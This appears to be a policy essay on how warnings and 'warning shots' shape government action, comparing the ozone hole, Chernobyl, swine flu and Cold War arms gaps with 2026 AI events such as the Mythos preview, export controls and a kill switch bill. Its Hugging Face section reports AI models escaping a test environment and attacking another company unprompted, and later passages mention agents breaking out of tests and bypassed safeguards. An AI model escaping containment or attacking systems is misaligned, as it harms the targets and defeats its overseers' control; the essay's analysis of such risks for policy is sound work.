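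Attention alone rarely changes policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three largely independent processes. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work out policies, often years before anyone wants them. Elections, pressure groups and the national mood make leaders more or less willing to act. Kingdon argued that major change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready policy and political will come together in what he called a policy window. Windows usually close quickly, so advocates need a proposal ready beforehand. He also found that a crisis seldom makes an issue important by itself, and usually has to reinforce an existing worry.

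### The ozone hole

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a cycle:

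Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed this in the ozone layer, but the argument had some success. In 1978 the US government banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols, for which cheap substitutes existed. Efforts to restrict CFCs further then stalled. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs.

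Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. The models had not predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

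The ozone hole probably helped bring about the Montreal Protocol by putting ozone back in the news, but it does not deserve all the credit. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates had left the hole out of the negotiations because scientists could not yet explain it. The measurements that firmly linked it to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing. The hole had a clearer effect in 1990, when governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

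Substitutes and money also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had mostly stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. American producers preferred worldwide limits to rules that applied only to them. Reagan's government was divided, and a study by his Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits of controls, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, far exceeded the costs.

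The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official estimates that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. On those figures the treaty was worth signing if the chance of getting the benefits was above

21 / 3,575 ≈ 0.6%

Even if the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs, the estimated benefits would have been $1,363 billion, so a chance of only about 1.5% of getting them would have justified the cost. The estimates are rough because they put a dollar value on lives saved over more than a century, but an error of a factor of ten would not have changed the decision. Nobody can give a president comparable estimates of the costs and benefits of slowing AI.

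### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Mikhail Gorbachev first spoke about it on television 18 days later and compared it with nuclear war. He warned that the world's nuclear arsenals could cause thousands of far worse disasters, and he extended a pause in Soviet nuclear tests. He later wrote that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse.

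Gorbachev drew a lesson from Chernobyl about a much larger danger. But he had already proposed abolishing nuclear weapons that January, so the accident reinforced a belief he held, as Kingdon would expect. People with other beliefs reached other conclusions. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and their government closed its reactors, while France kept building them. Western officials pointed out that their countries did not use the Soviet design and that the reactor had no proper containment building. They were right, but these differences also made the accident easy to explain away. Western designs could melt down too, as three reactors of an American design did at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

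The quickest international response to Chernobyl was a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments agreed within five months. It addressed only Soviet officials' failure to warn their neighbours about the radiation. An accident in 1975 at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had already revealed some of the same weaknesses, but the authorities did not tell the operators at Chernobyl about it.

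### Mythos and the order of 2 June

Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos on 7 April 2026 but let only selected organisations use it, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking skills as the main reason for not releasing it to the public. The card also covers automated AI R&D. Anthropic judged that Mythos could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Anthropic said it was "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading quickly for superhuman systems without stronger safeguards. Officials could read about both dangers in one document, but Anthropic had demonstrated only the hacking.

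That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed that they "went through the cyber risks", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

A specific danger to places where his voters live seems to have moved Vice President JD Vance more than a detailed story about an intelligence explosion. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. By that May he had read "AI 2027", with no known effect on policy. In April 2026, after a White House briefing, he told the heads of the largest AI companies that the new models threatened small-town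 banks, hospitals and water plants, and that everyone had to work together, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Sarkariforms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*.

David Sacks was less impressed, saying on his podcast that people were treating Mythos like "some existential threat" when it wasn't one as long as everyone used the new tools to improve their defences. Hassett, by contrast, likened the review process he expected to the approval of new medicines. By early May Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government examine their models before release, a practice close to the Biden-era testing that Trump had abandoned.

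Besides Mythos, the White House faced pressure from voters. GZERO Media notes that they were turning against data centres and that AI was becoming an election issue. But their unease had built up over years, whereas the meetings began within days of Anthropic's announcement, so Mythos better explains the meetings' timing.

The main result was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent had by then complained privately about slow progress. The order's text, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), shows that its drafters had cyber threats in mind. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities".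 Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws and bars the use of its provisions to create mandatory licensing. It does not mention self-improvement, loss of control or the use of AI in AI research.

This test would not cover a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking. Like other checks tied to release, it would come after the developer had begun using the model internally. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

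Analysts disagree about how much Mythos changed the administration's approach. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes a shift as Mythos emerged. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the order to Mythos but finds that concern about the model did "very little to change the overall approach". It notes that the leading companies had already agreed to similar tests with the Commerce Department. Both views are reasonable, because the administration had accepted that some models needed checking but still refused to make the checks compulsory.

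### The export controls of 12 June

Ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department required all foreign nationals to have a licence to use two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else, and then told Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed the licence requirement.

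Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that, to comply, it had to switch both models off for everyone. It argued that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick's letter is the best evidence of what officials feared. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reports a different trigger, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos 5. In both accounts, officials worried about who might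 use the models. In late June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and both models were back by 1 July. Lutnick attributed the reversal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The motive may not have been purely technical, since the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out, and calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026),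 Sacks blamed Anthropic for a reckless release, an explanation that would leave the rest of the industry with little to learn from the episode.

The episode did show that the US government can stop the use of a leading model within a day or so, which would matter in an intelligence explosion. But Lutnick used a trade law, and his restriction applied to foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign staff. As Anthropic described it, the directive would not have stopped American employees from using the models to build better ones.

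### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. Nobody had told the models to attack the company, so the incident was much closer to loss of control than anything officials had seen in the spring.

Trump was asked about it at the end of the month. He said "We're looking at controls", but he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second to China" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). He had taken the same position before the incident, and six weeks later he called the danger a hoax.

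Members of Congress were more alarmed, and they tended to see the incident as support for what they already wanted. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed government testing before OpenAI's disclosure. Afterwards he said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed it, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Democrats on the House homeland security committee wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing and said they were also concerned about its apparent failure to notice and stop the attack as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI's decisions "reckless". He also cited recent warnings about existential risk, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

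The kill switch proposal is a good example of Kingdon's ready policy. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a print date of 13 July, three days before the public knew about the attack. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, put it forward ten days later, when many people were talking about an AI system that had escaped. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An appeal would not suspend the order.

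But the draft excludes events during "structured testing", so lawyers could argue over whether it covers an attack that began in a test. It applies to companies that offer their technology to others, so its effect on a model kept for internal research is unclear. It also doesn't mention AI that conducts AI research, although Moran asked about that at a hearing in 2025.

### Did officials learn only about the danger they saw?

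If officials learn mainly from what they can see, each event should have made them worry about the danger it showed, and little about AI self-improvement. The record of 2026 mostly fits this prediction.

| Event | Danger officials stressed | Response | Does it mention AI-run research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos preview, April | Cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and utilities | Executive Order 14409 | No |
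| Release of Fable 5, June | Use by foreign military intelligence | Export controls | Not in the published extracts |
| Hugging Face incident, July | AI systems that escape control | AI Kill Switch Act, already drafted | No |

A fourth case is more surprising because it began with an argument. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about the race to build self-improving models, the senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune worked on a safety bill. IAPP cites people close to the talks who said his resignation was the main motive. But Semafor reported that Cruz described the bill as being about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which are more familiar dangers than the one Coxon had warned about. Negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's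 *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

There are clear exceptions. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, Jim Banks and 35 House members asked the administration to watch for AI that accelerates AI research, and in August two members proposed a bill to monitor it. So a hacking demonstration can lead people to think about AI self-improvement. But the idea had already reached Congress. A 2025 Senate bill, whose text is on congress.wiki, listed "automated AI development capabilities" among the subjects for a federal testing programme to study. Mythos may have made legislators more willing to raise a subject some of them had heard about earlier, much as Chernobyl made Gorbachev more willing to raise the subject of nuclear war.

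The pattern also doesn't prove that officials misread the evidence. Mythos was dangerous mainly because of its hacking skills, and Anthropic had concluded that the model did not greatly accelerate AI research. Treasury officials worry about banks because that is part of their job. A government can respond to cyberattacks first and intend to deal with self-improvement later, though the June order does not commit it to do so.

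### Waiting for a warning shot

AI risk researchers call an event that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic a "warning shot". The best argument for relying on warning shots is that they convince people when nothing else has. The administration's change of tone in April 2026 supports this. Waiting can also prevent mistakes. The chemists of 1974 were right about CFCs but did not foresee the ozone hole, and legislators who write detailed rules for self-improving AI now might regulate the wrong thing. In September, a coalition of advocates told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts "demand a strong response", and asked for binding standards and independent audits in a letter published by ARI (2026).

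However, a warning shot may come too late. The deadline for the voluntary testing framework, 1 August, came 158 days after the first internal use of Mythos, which is quick for a government. In Chan and colleagues' worked example of an intelligence explosion, the first doubling of software quality takes nearly as long. But if the same response began after the third doubling, the software would double three more times before the framework was due, becoming eight times as good. By September the White House had described its framework to a few companies but had still not published it.

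Officials can also explain a warning shot away, as Western governments partly did with Chernobyl and Sacks did with Fable 5. Even those who take it seriously may settle for a narrow fix. For example, one lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack seeks a California court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' computers without permission, Liu reports. Such an order would address the harm that occurred but wouldn't affect how OpenAI uses AI in its research.

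An intelligence explosion might cause no accidents in its early stages, so the ozone hole is a more useful precedent than past disasters. Publicly funded scientists had measured ozone at the same station since the 1950s, and they found that it had fallen much faster than anyone expected, though no disaster had happened. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a regular, independent measurement of how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

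Governments can prepare a response in advance and leave it unused until an event makes it politically possible, as the drafters of the kill switch bill did by luck. Lieu argues that procedures should be worked out before an emergency. He cites the June controls, for which officials had no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

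## Can a warning mislead a government or increase the danger?

A warning can make a danger worse even when the people giving it mean well. Fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to build one, while Germany's own programme stayed small. In 1999 a leader of al-Qaeda wrote that his enemies' public worries had drawn his attention to biological weapons. A mistaken warning also wastes money and may make officials slower to believe the next one. Warnings of an intelligence explosion carry all these risks. The most serious is starting a race, because some American officials already treat the prospect of powerful AI as a reason to hurry.

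### Racing a rival who is behind

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who study catastrophic risks, argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that two generations of American experts "sprinted when they did not need to". The physicists who briefed Roosevelt on fission feared a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons. But Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942, so the Manhattan Project did not deter a German bomb. The project used 0.4% of American output in 1944, led to nuclear weapons being developed sooner and produced secrets that the Soviet Union could steal.

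Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. They propose better intelligence about rivals, but that helps only if governments stop when they learn that a rival is far behind. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Work at Los Alamos continued, and Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only physicist who left because Germany was no longer a threat.

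At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few heavy bombers past Western observers more than once. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred within a few years. In 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, largely for bombers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes soon showed that the feared "bomber gap" did not exist and that the United States had more bombers than the Soviet Union.

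After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Americans began to worry about a "missile gap" instead. Intelligence estimates suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner at the time, who recalled that a 1961 estimate had counted four, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate gives 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States was ahead on either figure. It still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The early rush to build missiles also hastened the point at which a president would have only minutes to respond to a reported attack.

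Some strategists deny that American fears drove the arms race. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites 1970s research by Albert Wohlstetter, who concluded that the United States had not started it. An article in War on the Rocks refers to three Cold War studies that analysts began because they worried that a simple action-reaction model had distorted American policy. These are good reasons not to attribute the whole Soviet missile buildup to American warnings. But the warnings about the gaps still misled the United States into spending heavily to catch up with a country it was already ahead of.

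### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and high priority for AI equipment under defence procurement rules. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested that faster permits for data centres would also help, ThePrint reported. The commission offered little public evidence that China had a comparable project.

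Commissioners were still promoting the idea the following February, in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" that same month. But no government programme to acquire AGI appears to have followed. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which is meant to use AI in scientific research rather than to build AGI. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. More than 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion to it, according to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026).

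The commission has since stressed other subjects. In its 2025 report, it called for an initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is about how China spreads open AI models through its factories and collects the data they produce. In August the vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said the most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on China's data and on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models.

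These later documents show a real contest, but mostly over industry and data. If they accurately describe what China was doing in 2024, the commission was proposing a crash program against a rival that had none, much as in the missile gap. China's long official timetables for AI support this reading.

The evidence from 2026 is less clear. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap as Anthropic reported that its models were edging towards recursive self-improvement. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. American announcements may have encouraged these efforts, but Good published the idea in 1965, so Chinese researchers could have reached it without them. Companies can also race without government help, so the fate of the commission's proposal is weak evidence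 of whether a race is under way.

### The al-Qaeda memo

In 2011 Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" for the risk that discussing a dangerous idea will draw the wrong people's attention to it, even if the facts are already public. The best-known example is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military chief on 15 April 1999. In the parts reproduced in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, al-Zawahiri wrote that despite the extreme danger of biological weapons, al-Qaeda had become aware of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make.

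He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event* a few weeks later. So the alarm that helped produce a stockpile of medicines may also have reached al-Qaeda.

The memo is good evidence that warnings can do this, but it does not show how much difference they made. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, thought that the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo had interested al-Qaeda in such weapons. Bin Laden had also declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, so his deputy would probably have looked into biological ones eventually. The programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist failed to obtain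 a dangerous strain of anthrax. The American invasion of Afghanistan then forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory. Officials who exaggerated how easy the weapons were to make may even have encouraged al-Qaeda to underestimate the work. Even so, an American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies first thought.

In February 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had in his opinion done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but from the start OpenAI publicly justified itself partly by citing fear of what others might build.

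Warnings in 2026 probably carry less of this risk, because the few organisations with enough computing power to automate AI research at the frontier have known about the idea of an intelligence explosion for years. Warning governments still carries the risk, because a minister who has never heard of an intelligence explosion may learn from the same briefing that it is dangerous and that whoever starts one could become very powerful.

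### The case against planning for superintelligence

O'Shaughnessy (2023) made one of the clearest sceptical arguments in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. He argued that the urgency about superintelligence came from assuming that more data and computing power would keep producing better models, as they had recently. He thought that data might run out or costs could become too high, and that models still invented facts and failed on unfamiliar problems. He saw AI as the latest stage in the long-growing use of data and mathematics, with people still in charge of the work.

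O'Shaughnessy worried mainly about the effect on policy. Politicians have limited time, so attention to a hypothetical superintelligence could leave less for privacy, discrimination and jobs. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he proposed licences for future models and avoided hard questions about the products his company was already selling. Believing that superintelligence was imminent could also justify expensive measures, such as licences that small companies could not afford or harsher controls on chips for China. And if AI became a national security issue, governments would make decisions in closed meetings without the groups that know most about its effects on ordinary people.

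His technical doubts have held up only in part. Models did keep improving, and it is now hard to describe AI as only a tool in scientists' hands when Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D. But none of that work was fully autonomous in July 2026, and a shortage of data or computing power could still stop an acceleration. The 2026 evidence therefore weakens the claim that superintelligence is too speculative to plan for, but it does not prove that superintelligence is coming.

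The prediction about closed meetings has held up best. Under Trump's June order, the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models need attention, and an intelligence chief leads the Super Intelligence Force. The prediction about neglected problems has held up less well so far. Britain's new funding and the June order both focus mainly on cyber defence, which is useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Still, nobody can know what legislators would have done about privacy or jobs if they had heard less about extinction.

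In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology rejects the concept of AGI, calling it "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle. He disputes the assumptions that a machine can have a single, general kind of intelligence, that it would have goals of its own, as living things do, and that superior intelligence would give it almost unlimited power over the physical world. He would rather govern particular uses of computing.

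The first objection, about what counts as "general", matters less than it did, because a system that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else could still start an intelligence explosion. The July attack on Hugging Face partly answers the objection about goals, because OpenAI's models chose that target themselves, whether or not they wanted anything in a human sense. The objection about power is the strongest. Intelligence alone does not produce chips, electricity or experimental results, and people who warn of an explosion have to explain how better software would lead to control over the world. But a government can have reason to worry about cyberattacks or weapons that improve faster than its defences without expecting an all-powerful machine.

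Survey evidence also gives the sceptics some support. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers were judging one method, before the 2026 figures existed, and a government can't infer from their answers how likely AI is to take over AI research.

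### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also promotes the product as powerful. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI distorts debates about AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes inflated promises that have attracted unprecedented investment and political attention. In *Security expert*, Crilly (2026) reported the accusation that Anthropic's warnings about its own models were "pure hype". At the time, the company was presenting itself as more responsible than OpenAI and xAI.

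Baird replies that industries do not usually lobby for their own regulation or say that their products could cause a catastrophe. That is true of most industries, but large companies sometimes welcome rules that hurt their competitors more, and American producers of CFCs preferred worldwide limits to national ones for a similar reason. A better test is whether a company gives up anything it would want to keep if the warning were false. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed Anthropic that month in promising to slow down, and that it temporarily stopped training its strongest models. A pause is stronger evidence than a press release because the company gives up far more, but it is weaker if it is short or if the company has other reasons to stop, such as agents that keep breaking out of tests.

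Marketing cannot fully explain the alarm, because people who gain nothing from AI sales have given similar warnings, among them the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute and a researcher who resigned from Anthropic. But the companies' interest in sales is still a serious problem for the measurements. Anthropic used its own models to grade how far AI had taken over its research, and it paid for and partly censored METR's study of how fast its models were improving. A government has the same reason to demand audited figures whether it suspects the companies of exaggerating or of hiding something.

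People who warn about a rival country, including China, can also be accused of self-interest. The US Air Force was the most alarmed about the bomber gap, and it would have flown the new bombers. The 2024 commission's proposal would have brought contracts to AI companies. An official who discounts other warnings because they come from people who stand to gain should discount these too.

### Swine flu and the cost of a false alarm

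In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine influenza virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the plan in March, and Congress provided $135 million. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials stopped the campaign because the vaccine seemed to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse, for every 100,000 people who received it. The pandemic never came, and Sencer lost his job.

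Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated for the next administration, found in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%. In his memo to his superiors, Sencer called it "a strong possibility" and gave no number. The government also treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision, although it could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited.

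Giving odds protects a warning from an outcome like this. Suppose that an official thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be sound or an alarmist. If the forecaster says that something will happen this year, and such statements come true 90% of the time from sound forecasters and 10% of the time from alarmists, then after a quiet year the chance that the forecaster is sound falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

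Now suppose that the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance, and that the true chance is 10% if the forecaster is sound and 1% if not. After a quiet year the figure is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

The official still has almost as much reason to listen as before. Real officials may not reason this way, and the newspapers of 1977 did not.

The best measurements of the effect come from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This evidence is about households, which hear many warnings, but the false alarm over the missile gap may have had a similar effect on the American government. Albert Wohlstetter found that through most of the 1960s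 the Pentagon underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, though analysts may have had reasons other than embarrassment over the earlier mistake.

Officials can also learn the right lesson from a false alarm. When another swine flu virus appeared in 2009, the American government ordered vaccine first and decided later whether to use it, and this time there was a pandemic. Requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI is a similar way to prepare before making a larger decision. If no intelligence explosion came, that rule would be much easier to defend than a long halt to AI development.

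People sometimes disagree about whether a warning was false even after the danger has passed. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January. Engineers credited the repairs. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy, which had done much less, also had few serious problems. If governments slow AI down and no intelligence explosion follows, they can expect the same argument about whether their precautions were needed.

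### Warnings that led to caution and warnings that led to speed

Officials have drawn opposite conclusions from comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Gibbons observes that people who want to govern AI look to nuclear treaties and inspectors, while others call for a new Manhattan Project. The comparison therefore doesn't favour either side until someone says what a leader should learn from it. Gibbons also compares the heads of AI companies to a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because one person can decide to release a model that affects millions.

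Officials who present AI as a prize that one country will win have mostly argued for speed. Brian Babin chairs the House science committee, which has before it the bill to monitor self-improving AI. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Babin (2026) wrote that America must do "whatever it takes" to win. In *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, Quaggin (2026) reported that two senior Republicans, Jim Banks and Brian Mast, feared that China was eroding the American lead. Banks also wants the government to test for loss of control, which shows that fear of losing the lead can coexist with concern about AI's risks.

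Officials have been more careful when warned of harm to their own side. Mythos threatened American banks and hospitals, and the Trump administration responded with reviews of new models, although it kept them voluntary. Burnham called for international guardrails after hearing that people might lose control of AI. The broad warnings about extinction in September led to company pledges and a voluntary accord, but Trump called the danger a hoax, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, as Lau and colleagues report.

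A leader's choice depends partly on whether the winner of the race could control what it had built. Let c be the chance that it could, G the gain from winning with control, and D the loss if control failed. For a country that was sure to win, racing would be better than an agreement that both sides kept if

c × G > (1 − c) × D

If D is ten times G, c has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. People who talk only about the prize are in effect assuming that c is close to 1. The formula also assumes that the rival keeps the agreement. JD Vance's worry that China would keep going is a reason to doubt that, and a warning about AI's dangers can't remove the doubt without some way to check what the rival is doing.

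A government's response to a warning depends on more than the wording. Officials who already want to compete with China tend to choose the language of a race, and nobody appears to have tested different wordings of a warning about an intelligence explosion on people in government. Still, the pattern is strong enough that anyone giving such a warning should expect some listeners to see an opportunity in it.

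Besides racing or slowing down, a government can try to slow its rival. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement as central to the American debate over technology controls on China. It describes a choice between a more transactional approach and strict enforcement of limits on chips and computing power. O'Shaughnessy had warned in 2023 that belief in superintelligence could push those controls further. Strict enforcement might give American companies more time to be careful, but they could also use that time to automate their research.
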